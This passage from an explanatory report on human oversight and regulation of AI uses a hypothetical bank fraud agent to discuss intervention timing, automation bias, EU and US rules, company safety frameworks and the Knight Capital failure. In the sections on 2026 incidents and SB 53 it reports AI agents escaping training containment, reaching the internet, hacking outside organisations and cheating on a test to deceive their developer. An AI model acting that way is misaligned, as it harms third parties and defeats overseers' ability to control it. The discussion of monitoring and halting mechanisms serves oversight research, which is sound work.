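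An employee can have the wrong intentions without malice. If the bank pays its fraud team for each theft it prevents, she has a reason to leave doubtful freezes in place. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where one manager must both pick the best candidates and correct unfairness in the software's rankings. They also note that accountability can help or harm oversight. Having to justify her decisions may make the employee more careful, but if she must file a report only when she overrides the agent, she may leave a mistake uncorrected to avoid the report.

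The four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. That makes the scheme flexible, but a bank deciding how many people to hire still needs thresholds. Under the scheme, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, while someone who lacks any of the three is not, whatever her job title.

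An experiment with people overseeing drones suggests that the conditions affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less informed about the situation than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and the drone's crash. The finding concerns how people felt, so it doesn't establish that they were worse at preventing crashes. Still, if an employer removes an overseer's choices, she may stop trying to understand what is on her screen, even if the screen stays the same.

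### The time available

Intervention also has to be fast enough. A person can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm.

The time to notice a fault and the time to harm both start when the fault begins. The time to decide starts only when someone notices the fault, and the time to stop starts only when someone decides to act. Suppose the bank's agent malfunctions and starts freezing the accounts of 2,000 innocent customers an hour. The fraud team takes ten minutes to notice and five more to decide, and the halt takes 35 seconds.

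| Stage | Duration | Wrongful freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 minutes | 333 |
| Deciding | 5 minutes | 167 |
| Halting | 35 seconds | 19 |
| Total | 15 minutes 35 seconds | about 520 |

Only about 19 of the 520 freezes happen after the order to halt, so an instant stop button would spare only those customers. An alert that went off after two minutes instead of ten would spare about 267. If the bank has money for only one improvement, it should buy the alert.

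The automatic stop at 500 freezes an hour would help little here, because at 2,000 an hour the agent takes about 15 minutes to reach the limit, and the team gives its order then anyway. A limit of 100 would halt the agent after about three minutes. It would seldom trigger by mistake, since the normal rate is 25 an hour, though a real wave of fraud could still set it off.

The time to harm depends on which harm the bank wants to prevent. The agent freezes the first account immediately, so no human on the loop can prevent that. But if the fault began at noon and a customer's rent leaves her account at six in the evening, the bank has six hours to prevent a missed payment. Halting the agent is not enough, because 520 accounts remain frozen, and one employee would need 87 hours to review them at ten minutes each. The bank needs a way to lift all the freezes since noon together, even though this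 would probably also unfreeze about half a dozen accounts with real fraud.

Some harms happen too quickly for a human supervisor to stop them. If a stolen payment clears in seconds and the bank cannot recover it, a person monitoring the system will be too late to override it. The bank has to hold the payment until someone approves it, or rely on an automatic limit.

### The incidents of 2026 and OpenAI's response

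An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 gives real times for the same stages. On 20 September, an agent reached the public internet from a training environment that should have prevented this, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

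The agent therefore had access for about 162 minutes. The monitoring worked reasonably well, but about nine-tenths of that time passed between someone acknowledging the alert and the halt. If the alert had the highest priority, OpenAI's August rule gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the run. In that case, they should have paused it about 42 minutes after the first query, two hours earlier than they did.

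In other cases, people learned of the problem much later, or from someone else. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. The authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. Transluce, an outside organisation, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI did not confirm this, and the department found no evidence of any effect on its site or databases. Anthropic, another developer, admitted that its agents had left a test environment and hacked three organisations.

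When the owner of the outside system finds out about an agent's actions after everyone else, only the developer can stop the agent in time. The Australian officials could protect their own website, but they couldn't stop OpenAI's agent, and for about three months they had no reason to look for a way to do so.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. It kept its largest planned run on hold while staff tested the model's behaviour in smaller runs. After the September incident it paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. TechSpot reports that work would resume only after OpenAI had validated its fixes and finished further adversarial testing.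 The company planned to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved.

These pauses were direct control, since the company's staff stopped its own systems. They came after the incidents, so the September pause could not undo the agent's contact with the chatbot, but it gave engineers time to fix the environment before another model could do the same.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides safeguards between research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that models are now trained without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the training job should stop automatically.

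OpenAI built a central system that lets a person halt its research models by connecting all the jobs in which they produce output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Without such a system, staff may first have to find out where a job is running and who can end it. Control Room could have saved more than two hours in September if that search caused most of the delay, but very little if staff spent the time deciding whether to act.

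OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if Control Room itself goes down. This design is sensible for research, where an unnecessary halt mainly wastes time and money. A bank that copied it would lose its fraud protection whenever the control system crashed, and a criminal who found a way to crash the control system could switch off the protection at will. In either setting, halting output doesn't recall what the system has already sent.

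### Why people miss mistakes

The employee can have a good stop button and enough time, and still fail to notice anything wrong. One reason is automation bias. Sterz and colleagues, drawing on earlier psychological research, explain that people rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information themselves. This is especially likely when the machine is usually right, because it then makes sense for people to focus on other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

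The bank's employee may be strongly tempted to approve proposals without reading them. If 2 per cent of the 300 daily proposals are wrong, she could approve them all, be right 98 per cent of the time and finish early. Her manager might praise her accuracy, although she had caught none of the six mistakes. The bank should measure the share of mistakes she catches rather than her overall accuracy.

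The agent's opinion can also affect how an employee reads the evidence. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees that software has rated a defendant as likely to reoffend. The rating acts as an anchor and draws the judge's attention to facts that fit it. Similarly, an employee who first reads "94 per cent likely to be fraud" may find a payment to a foreign hotel suspicious, when she would otherwise have guessed that the customer was on holiday.

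Some people instead trust a system too little, or themselves too much, and override decisions that were accurate or fair. Each such override at the bank could return an account to a thief. Training the employee to be more suspicious of the agent will therefore help only if she becomes better at telling its good decisions from its bad ones.

Sterz and colleagues report a broader objection to human oversight, that there is no reliable way yet to combine people and machines so that they decide better together than either does alone. Critics also find it odd to install a system because it outperforms human experts and then ask those experts to catch its errors. But Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators did find errors in automated systems, and research on what helps them do so, and they judge the evidence to be mixed. The bank therefore has to check whether a reviewer it hires is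 catching mistakes.

### Ways to help the person in charge

Better alerts can make the review load manageable. Suppose a separate program checks all 600 daily freezes and flags 11 of the 12 wrongful ones, along with 5 per cent of the correct ones. The employee receives about 40 alerts, of which 29 are false alarms. At ten minutes each, they take 6 hours and 40 minutes, so one person can review them all carefully. If she judges them all correctly, she reverses 11 wrongful freezes a day. If she reviewed 40 freezes chosen at random instead, she would usually reverse one at most.

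The program is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. If both were trained on the same records, both may classify a seasonal worker's irregular pay as fraud, and the program would then flag few of the agent's mistakes. The bank can check for this by having someone review a small random sample of the freezes that the program didn't flag.

Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal kind of selective review, conformal prediction. For each case, the system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has more, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people who chose only from the proposed set made more accurate decisions.

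At the bank, the possible answers are "fraud" and "honest". If the system gives a single answer for 255 of the 300 proposals, the employee can spend ten minutes on each of the other 45 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If each set has a 99 per cent probability of containing the right answer, up to about three of the 300 sets a day would leave it out. A set that contains both answers can't be wrong, so these mistakes would all be among the cases that nobody reviews. The probability also holds only while new cases resemble the ones the bank used to set up the system, and thieves have good reason to change their methods.

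Training can help people with the cases they do see. Sterz and colleagues report that practising on a system's errors can make people better at recognising such errors later, although the benefits of training have been inconsistent across studies. The bank could keep up the practice by mixing a few old, known mistakes into the daily proposals. If the employee catches 12 of 20 in a month, her manager can estimate what share of real mistakes she misses. Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies collect similar evidence by reviewing how well their oversight worked.

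To reduce anchoring, the bank could have the employee form her own view before she sees the agent's. Sterz and colleagues say that making people think about a case first seems to weaken the effect, though it also makes them like the system less. This extra step also takes time, so it suits the 45 doubtful cases better than all 300.

The job can also be made less dull. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and theories of work design, connects the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues with a job that is stimulating, gives people autonomy and lets them master the task. It accepts that good design cannot stop someone with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. This gives reason to expect better oversight, which a bank could test by comparing how many known mistakes its staff catch before and after it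 changes the job.

Variable autonomy changes how much the agent may do alone. Manheim and Homewood think it could help give people real control, provided they can understand the situation and judge it quickly enough. The bank's agent might freeze an account by itself when a stolen card is being used in two countries at once, but ask for approval before acting on a salary account. An employee could also tighten the rules for an afternoon when the payroll data looks strange.

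The bank would have to decide what happens when the reviewers fall behind. Letting the agent freeze more accounts without approval would clear the backlog fastest, but a sudden surge in proposals may be the first sign of a malfunction, and the extra autonomy would then remove human review when customers need it. Slowing the agent down gives the employee time to find out whether the agent is malfunctioning or the thefts are real, but it also lets some thefts through.

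## How laws, standards and norms change what AI systems do

A law on wrongful account freezes affects a bank's AI agent only after other people turn the duty lawmakers wrote into specifications, policies and code. Reports of what went wrong may eventually lead lawmakers to revise that duty. Everyone involved has to interpret what they receive, and part of the original purpose can get lost each time.

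### From a rule to a running system

Suppose a legislature requires banks to "promptly" hear any customer who disputes an account freeze. The table traces this hypothetical duty from the legislature to the software and back.

| Step | What happens to the duty | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Lawmakers pass the duty but drop small businesses after banks object | Protection for a shop that can't pay its staff |
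| Standards body | Engineers and bank representatives define "promptly" as one working day | A customer locked out on Friday evening may wait until the end of Monday |
| Company policy | The bank starts the clock once the customer has proved her identity | The days she spends finding documents no longer count |
| Engineer | A developer puts the identity check inside the bank's app | The app doesn't admit customers whose accounts are frozen |
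| System | The agent freezes accounts, and the app waits for documents | Locked-out customers get no hearing |
| Incident report | The bank reports every hearing that missed the deadline | The clock never started for these customers, so the bank has nothing to report |
| Revision | Lawmakers look at the figures | They find no late hearings and leave the law alone |

Nobody in this example acts in bad faith, and most of the choices are easy to defend. An identity check, for instance, keeps thieves from unfreezing accounts. The worst loss is in the report, because it hides all the earlier ones. The supervisor's figure measures late hearings, but the harm is that people are left without money. If she called fifty customers with frozen accounts, she would probably find the fault in an afternoon.

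People can also add to a rule as they pass it down. The bank might promise a hearing within two hours because it wants to keep its customers, and the developer might add a telephone line for anyone who can't open the app.

### What a law can require

A design rule prescribes a feature, such as a block on freezing salary accounts without approval. Inspectors can easily check for the block, but the rule may make little sense once banks use a different kind of software. A testing rule prescribes a result, such as fewer than 1 per cent of freezes in a trial hitting innocent customers, and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. However, the trial is weak evidence of how the system will treat customers who differ from those in it.

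Permits, like those for driverless cars, let an authority refuse approval at the start or withdraw it later. But the authority needs staff who can evaluate the software, and slow reviews delay good products as well as bad ones.

Disclosure rules leave it to others to act on what is published. If every bank had to publish how often it wrongly freezes accounts, customers could move to a better bank and journalists could ask the worst one for an explanation. This works only if people see the figures, can compare them and have another bank to move to.

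Liability is the duty to compensate people for harm. A customer who loses her home after her bank's software wrongly freezes her account might sue the bank, which might try to recover the money from the software company. Liability can apply even if nobody foresaw the particular fault or wrote a rule against it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software as a product, which makes it easier to claim compensation for some kinds of harm. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

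A company that might have to pay compensation has a reason to prevent harm, but often not a strong enough one. Suppose a fault in a company's software will cause ten evictions, each costing the customer $50,000, and the company could fix it for $300,000. The fix is worth making because it prevents $500,000 of harm. But if only four customers sue and win, the company pays $200,000 and saves money by leaving the fault alone. The other six may be unable to afford a lawyer or to prove that the fault caused their eviction.

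### The European route through standards

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include tools that assess people's creditworthiness, but not software that detects financial fraud. The duties would therefore probably not apply to the bank's fraud agent, but they would apply to a tool that decides who gets a loan from the same bank.

The Act sets general requirements for the loan tool, on matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Commission asks private European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write the details. If the Commission accepts the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the document becomes a harmonised standard. A developer who follows it gets a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume the tool meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.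 Developers may use another method, but then they have to show that it meets those requirements.

Before selling the loan tool, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment. Developers assess this kind of tool themselves, by checking their documents and quality controls against the Act and signing a declaration. Independent bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already needed outside approval. Once the tool is on sale, the developer must report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, which can also demand documents, order corrections or take the tool off the market.

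In *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024) ask which of these choices belong in the law. Legislatures adopt laws democratically and anyone can read them for free, whereas private bodies write the standards and readers usually have to pay for them. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered the release of harmonised standards on toy safety, but someone refused a loan might still have to buy a standard to learn how the law applies to them.

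The Court has also held, in cases about other kinds of delegated rules, that policy choices belong to the legislature. Ho-Dac and Martinez report that legal scholars count questions of fundamental rights among these choices. Such questions can be hard to separate from technical ones. A committee that decides how to measure a loan tool's accuracy may also be deciding how many reliable borrowers a bank may turn away to avoid one bad debt.

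Work on the standards took longer than planned. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the first high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed changes to the timetable in November 2025, and EU lawmakers adopted them on 8 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The duties for loan tools and other listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws begin on 2 August 2028. The law firm Orrick writes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that problems with technical standards helped cause the delay.

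Waiting made sense because, without the standards, a small developer would have had to guess what the law required and might have rebuilt its tool once they appeared. But people applying for loans must wait another sixteen months for the protection, and some may wait longer. Orrick notes that a system on the market before December 2027 falls under the duties only if its developer substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A developer could therefore avoid the duties by releasing a loan tool in November 2027 and putting off major changes, including ones that would make it fairer.

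The amendment also requires the Commission to request a single set of standards that companies can follow for both the AI Act and existing product laws. It gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. AKOS lists exceptions, including systems used by financial institutions, which remain under national authorities. If several European banks bought the same faulty loan tool, their supervisors would have to share information to notice that the banks had the same problem.

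### When a fine is large enough

A company that cares only about money will comply with a rule if

cost of complying < chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose complying with a rule costs a bank $2 million and the fine for ignoring it is $10 million. If the supervisor has a 10 per cent chance of catching the bank, the expected fine is $1 million, so the bank saves money by breaking the rule. At 25 per cent the expected fine is $2.5 million, so complying is cheaper. The two options cost the same at 20 per cent.

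Lawmakers could get the same expected fine of $2.5 million by keeping the chance of detection at 10 per cent and raising the fine to $25 million. This seems cheaper than hiring inspectors, but it doesn't work against a company that can't pay. A start-up with $4 million can lose no more than that, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 50 per cent before a $2 million safeguard made financial sense. Lawmakers might require such companies to have insurance or a permit.

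The calculation also leaves out reputation. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the $10 million fine would be enough if exposure also cost the bank more than $10 million in lost business. A well-known bank might expect to lose that much, but a software supplier that customers have never heard of might not. Managers' interests may also differ from their company's. A manager who earns a bonus for this year's savings may have left before the company is fined. Other managers obey a law because it is the law, even when they could get away with breaking it.

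A penalty can discourage a company from looking for its own faults. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company has a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it. They suggest setting minimum requirements and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that they aren't punished for finding problems.

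New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of a law with weak detection of violations. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose job applicants have had to commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation.

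In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, since some may not use automated hiring tools. The law also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters make the real decisions, even if they never disagree with the software.

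The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When it reviewed 32 companies itself, it found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

If all 17 violations were real, the department caught about 6 per cent of the violations among the employers it reviewed. An employer that broke the law every day for a year could owe about $547,000, but at that detection rate its expected fine would be about $32,000. The expected fine would be lower still for the many employers the department never reviewed. Raising the fine would help less than showing the city's inspectors what the state's auditors had looked for.

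Better inspection would not fix every problem. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits. They found that lobbying had narrowed the range of tools the law covers, that auditors struggled to get data, and that people disagreed about what counted as a proper audit. Even if an employer published an audit on time, applicants might learn little about how the tool would treat them.

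### Norms among AI companies

Companies wrote many of the rules for the most capable AI models before governments did. In a safety framework, a company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. For example, it might decide that once a model can break into well-defended computers without help, nobody may use the model, even internally, until security improves. If the company breaks such a promise, employees can resign or complain publicly, and customers can go elsewhere.

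OpenAI's framework failed in one case in 2026 and worked in another. After the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) asked whether the models had reached "critical", the highest level of danger in the framework. Outside experts thought they had, and OpenAI didn't answer directly. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found that a forthcoming model, Astra, reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security. The framework affected what engineers did once OpenAI accepted that the model had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI controlled when that happened.

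In 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have protected their weights without describing how, so the scores are better evidence of what outsiders can check than of what companies do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies, has warned that many developers are quietly retreating from their safety commitments, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco.

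Some companies want to build norms into the models themselves. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. THE Journal, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), reports that the code requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If the bank's agent followed such a code and lacked permission to freeze a suspicious account, it would report the problem and wait rather than look for another employee's password. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so the code could influence its staff but not yet its models. The company planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

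Norms are harder to keep when competitors can gain by ignoring them. In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. If the probability is one in four, its perplexity is 4. Better prediction lowers perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

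Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Kaplan objected to the measure more than to the agreement. Any such agreement needs a measure that competitors can check on one another's models. Otherwise, a developer that slows down will have to trust the others' claims that they have slowed down too.

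### California's first year with SB 53

California has made one of these norms binding. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes for frontier AI from the United States and abroad. All nine include a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce risk and some form of publication. CSIS finds that American states have passed the modest bills, which resemble what companies already do, while the strictest have failed.

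An AI bill can lose significant requirements before it becomes law. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a shutdown capability. Legislators added a duty to use outside evaluators to its successor, SB 53, in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and Newsom signed the bill that September. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry.

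California's SB 53, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), places most of its duties on developers of frontier models with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the relevant authority within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law protects employees who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for its civil penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

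The fine for a single violation is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company in this group. Even if the state caught every violation, avoiding one fine would not justify spending $2 million on a safeguard. The law's effect therefore depends on fines for repeated violations adding up, on damage to a company's reputation, and on staff who want to follow their company's framework.

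Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect in January 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this and said that the wording of its framework had been ambiguous, as Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune. When a law requires a company to follow a document the company wrote, vague wording helps the company because it can explain afterwards what it meant.

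Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, yet an official at the state's emergency office told lawmakers in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena attribute this to how SB 53 defines a critical incident. The law lists four kinds, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

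The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by cheating on its test, and OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. But the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it was hard to show that it made a catastrophe more likely. Arnold and Llerena object that the state would often have to investigate to establish these facts, when a report is meant to tell it that an investigation might be needed. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or show that security has failed.

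The public learned of OpenAI's part in the attack because OpenAI disclosed it. The company also let outside researchers investigate, though the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee, told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can't settle the question by counting incident reports, because the law exempts the reports from public-records requests and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

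Other laws gave the state more power. In September the attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, and in November he sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than modern AI. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that figure is right, OpenAI lost control of its agents far more often than the public knew. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of other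 incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

Technical progress may also be moving models out of the law's reach. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The legislature expected the definition to become outdated and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked for a stricter law after the summer's incidents.

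### Outside review of Anthropic

Under SB 53, developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any. Anthropic has still let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review its risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The argument is based on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic would probably limit the damage if one misbehaved.

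In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

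If the risk is low because of good safeguards, it may stay low when the next model arrives, but if it is low only because the models are too weak, each improvement removes some of the protection. Someone who read only Anthropic's public report could have agreed with its conclusion and been wrong about how long it would hold.

The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive further data from Anthropic about the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the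 company's own early-warning threshold. A bank supervisor would normally have a legal right to see such data, but METR depended on an invitation, and a company with more to hide might not invite a reviewer.

### Whether rules are too slow

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. If the current timetable holds, loan applicants will first benefit from its requirements for high-risk systems in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. A bank may replace its software several times in that period. Critics of regulation conclude that lawmakers will always write rules for the previous generation of AI.

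The criticism is strongest against rules that prescribe a particular technology. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) describe an alternative: the law requires each company to study its own risks, plan how to control them and follow the plan. They argue that this suits industries where companies differ too much for one prescribed method and regulators can't easily measure the result. For example, many food producers must work out where contamination could enter their own process and monitor those points, because a rule written for a fish cannery would be little use to a slaughterhouse.

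A management-based law might require a bank to find out how its fraud agent could lock out honest customers, to set limits on the agent and test them, and to repeat the work whenever it changes the agent. If the bank installs a new agent in March, it has to write a new plan then, without the legislature having to pass a new law.

Some evidence suggests that such laws work. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied about 31,000 American factories, some in the 14 states that required pollution prevention plans. Factories under these laws cut their toxic releases by more than the others did. However, pollution is easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe. A factory manager can weigh the chemicals before and after a change, while an AI company may have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

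SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how to implement the law, calls the underlying problem an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act early, they may lock in bad policies, and if they wait, people may be exposed to serious harm. The report recommends letting companies design their safeguards, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it.

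The weakness of SB 53 is that a company can loosen its framework as well as tighten it. Anthropic's August report lists changes since its previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A developer might move a threshold because it has learned more about the danger, or because its next model is about to cross the old one. The published reasons help outsiders judge which, but the law doesn't let the state reject a framework for being too lax.

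Lawmakers can close part of that gap without prescribing technology. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have limited power to update what companies must report, and the power to investigate after a serious incident. Illinois has passed a law similar to SB 53 that, according to CSIS, requires outside evaluation. A developer in Illinois can still revise its safety plan as quickly as its models change, but an outside evaluator must also judge whether the plan works.

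## How trading, driverless cars and weapons combine the two

Traders, carmakers and armed forces combined direct and indirect control long before companies began using AI agents. Their records show who could intervene when a machine went wrong, how quickly they did, and whether the rules had prepared them for it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that the trouble began with code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

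Knight's order router took each large "parent" order, split it into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg did this too, using a counter to track when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg without it.

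In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors, and reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders for the new programme reached the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which had no working counter and so never stopped sending child orders.

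The table combines the SEC's account with Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced's analysis of NYSE trading volume in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. The time of the exchange's call comes from a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | A Knight system starts sending staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them |
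| 9:30 | The market opens and the eighth server begins flooding it with orders |
| First minute | Total NYSE volume is 12 per cent above its recent average |
| Third minute | Volume is 116 per cent above average |
| About 9:35 | NYSE officials telephone Knight, whose staff struggle to find the source |
| 9:58 | The excess volume peaks at about six times the average |
| About 10:15 | The faulty orders have stopped and volume is close to normal |

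During these 45 minutes, Knight's engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This left Power Peg on all eight, so more incoming orders triggered it. By the end, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades.

People noticed the problem within about five minutes, but most of the damage came later. Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that they would have expected someone to stop the program within a minute or two. But the SEC found that Knight had given its engineers no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The exchange could also cut Knight off, but it called several times before deciding to do so.

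An automatic limit would have stopped the orders much faster. The unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block an order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. If these positions built up evenly, they grew by about $148 million a minute and passed the limit in about a second. The firm's main monitoring screen didn't show the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

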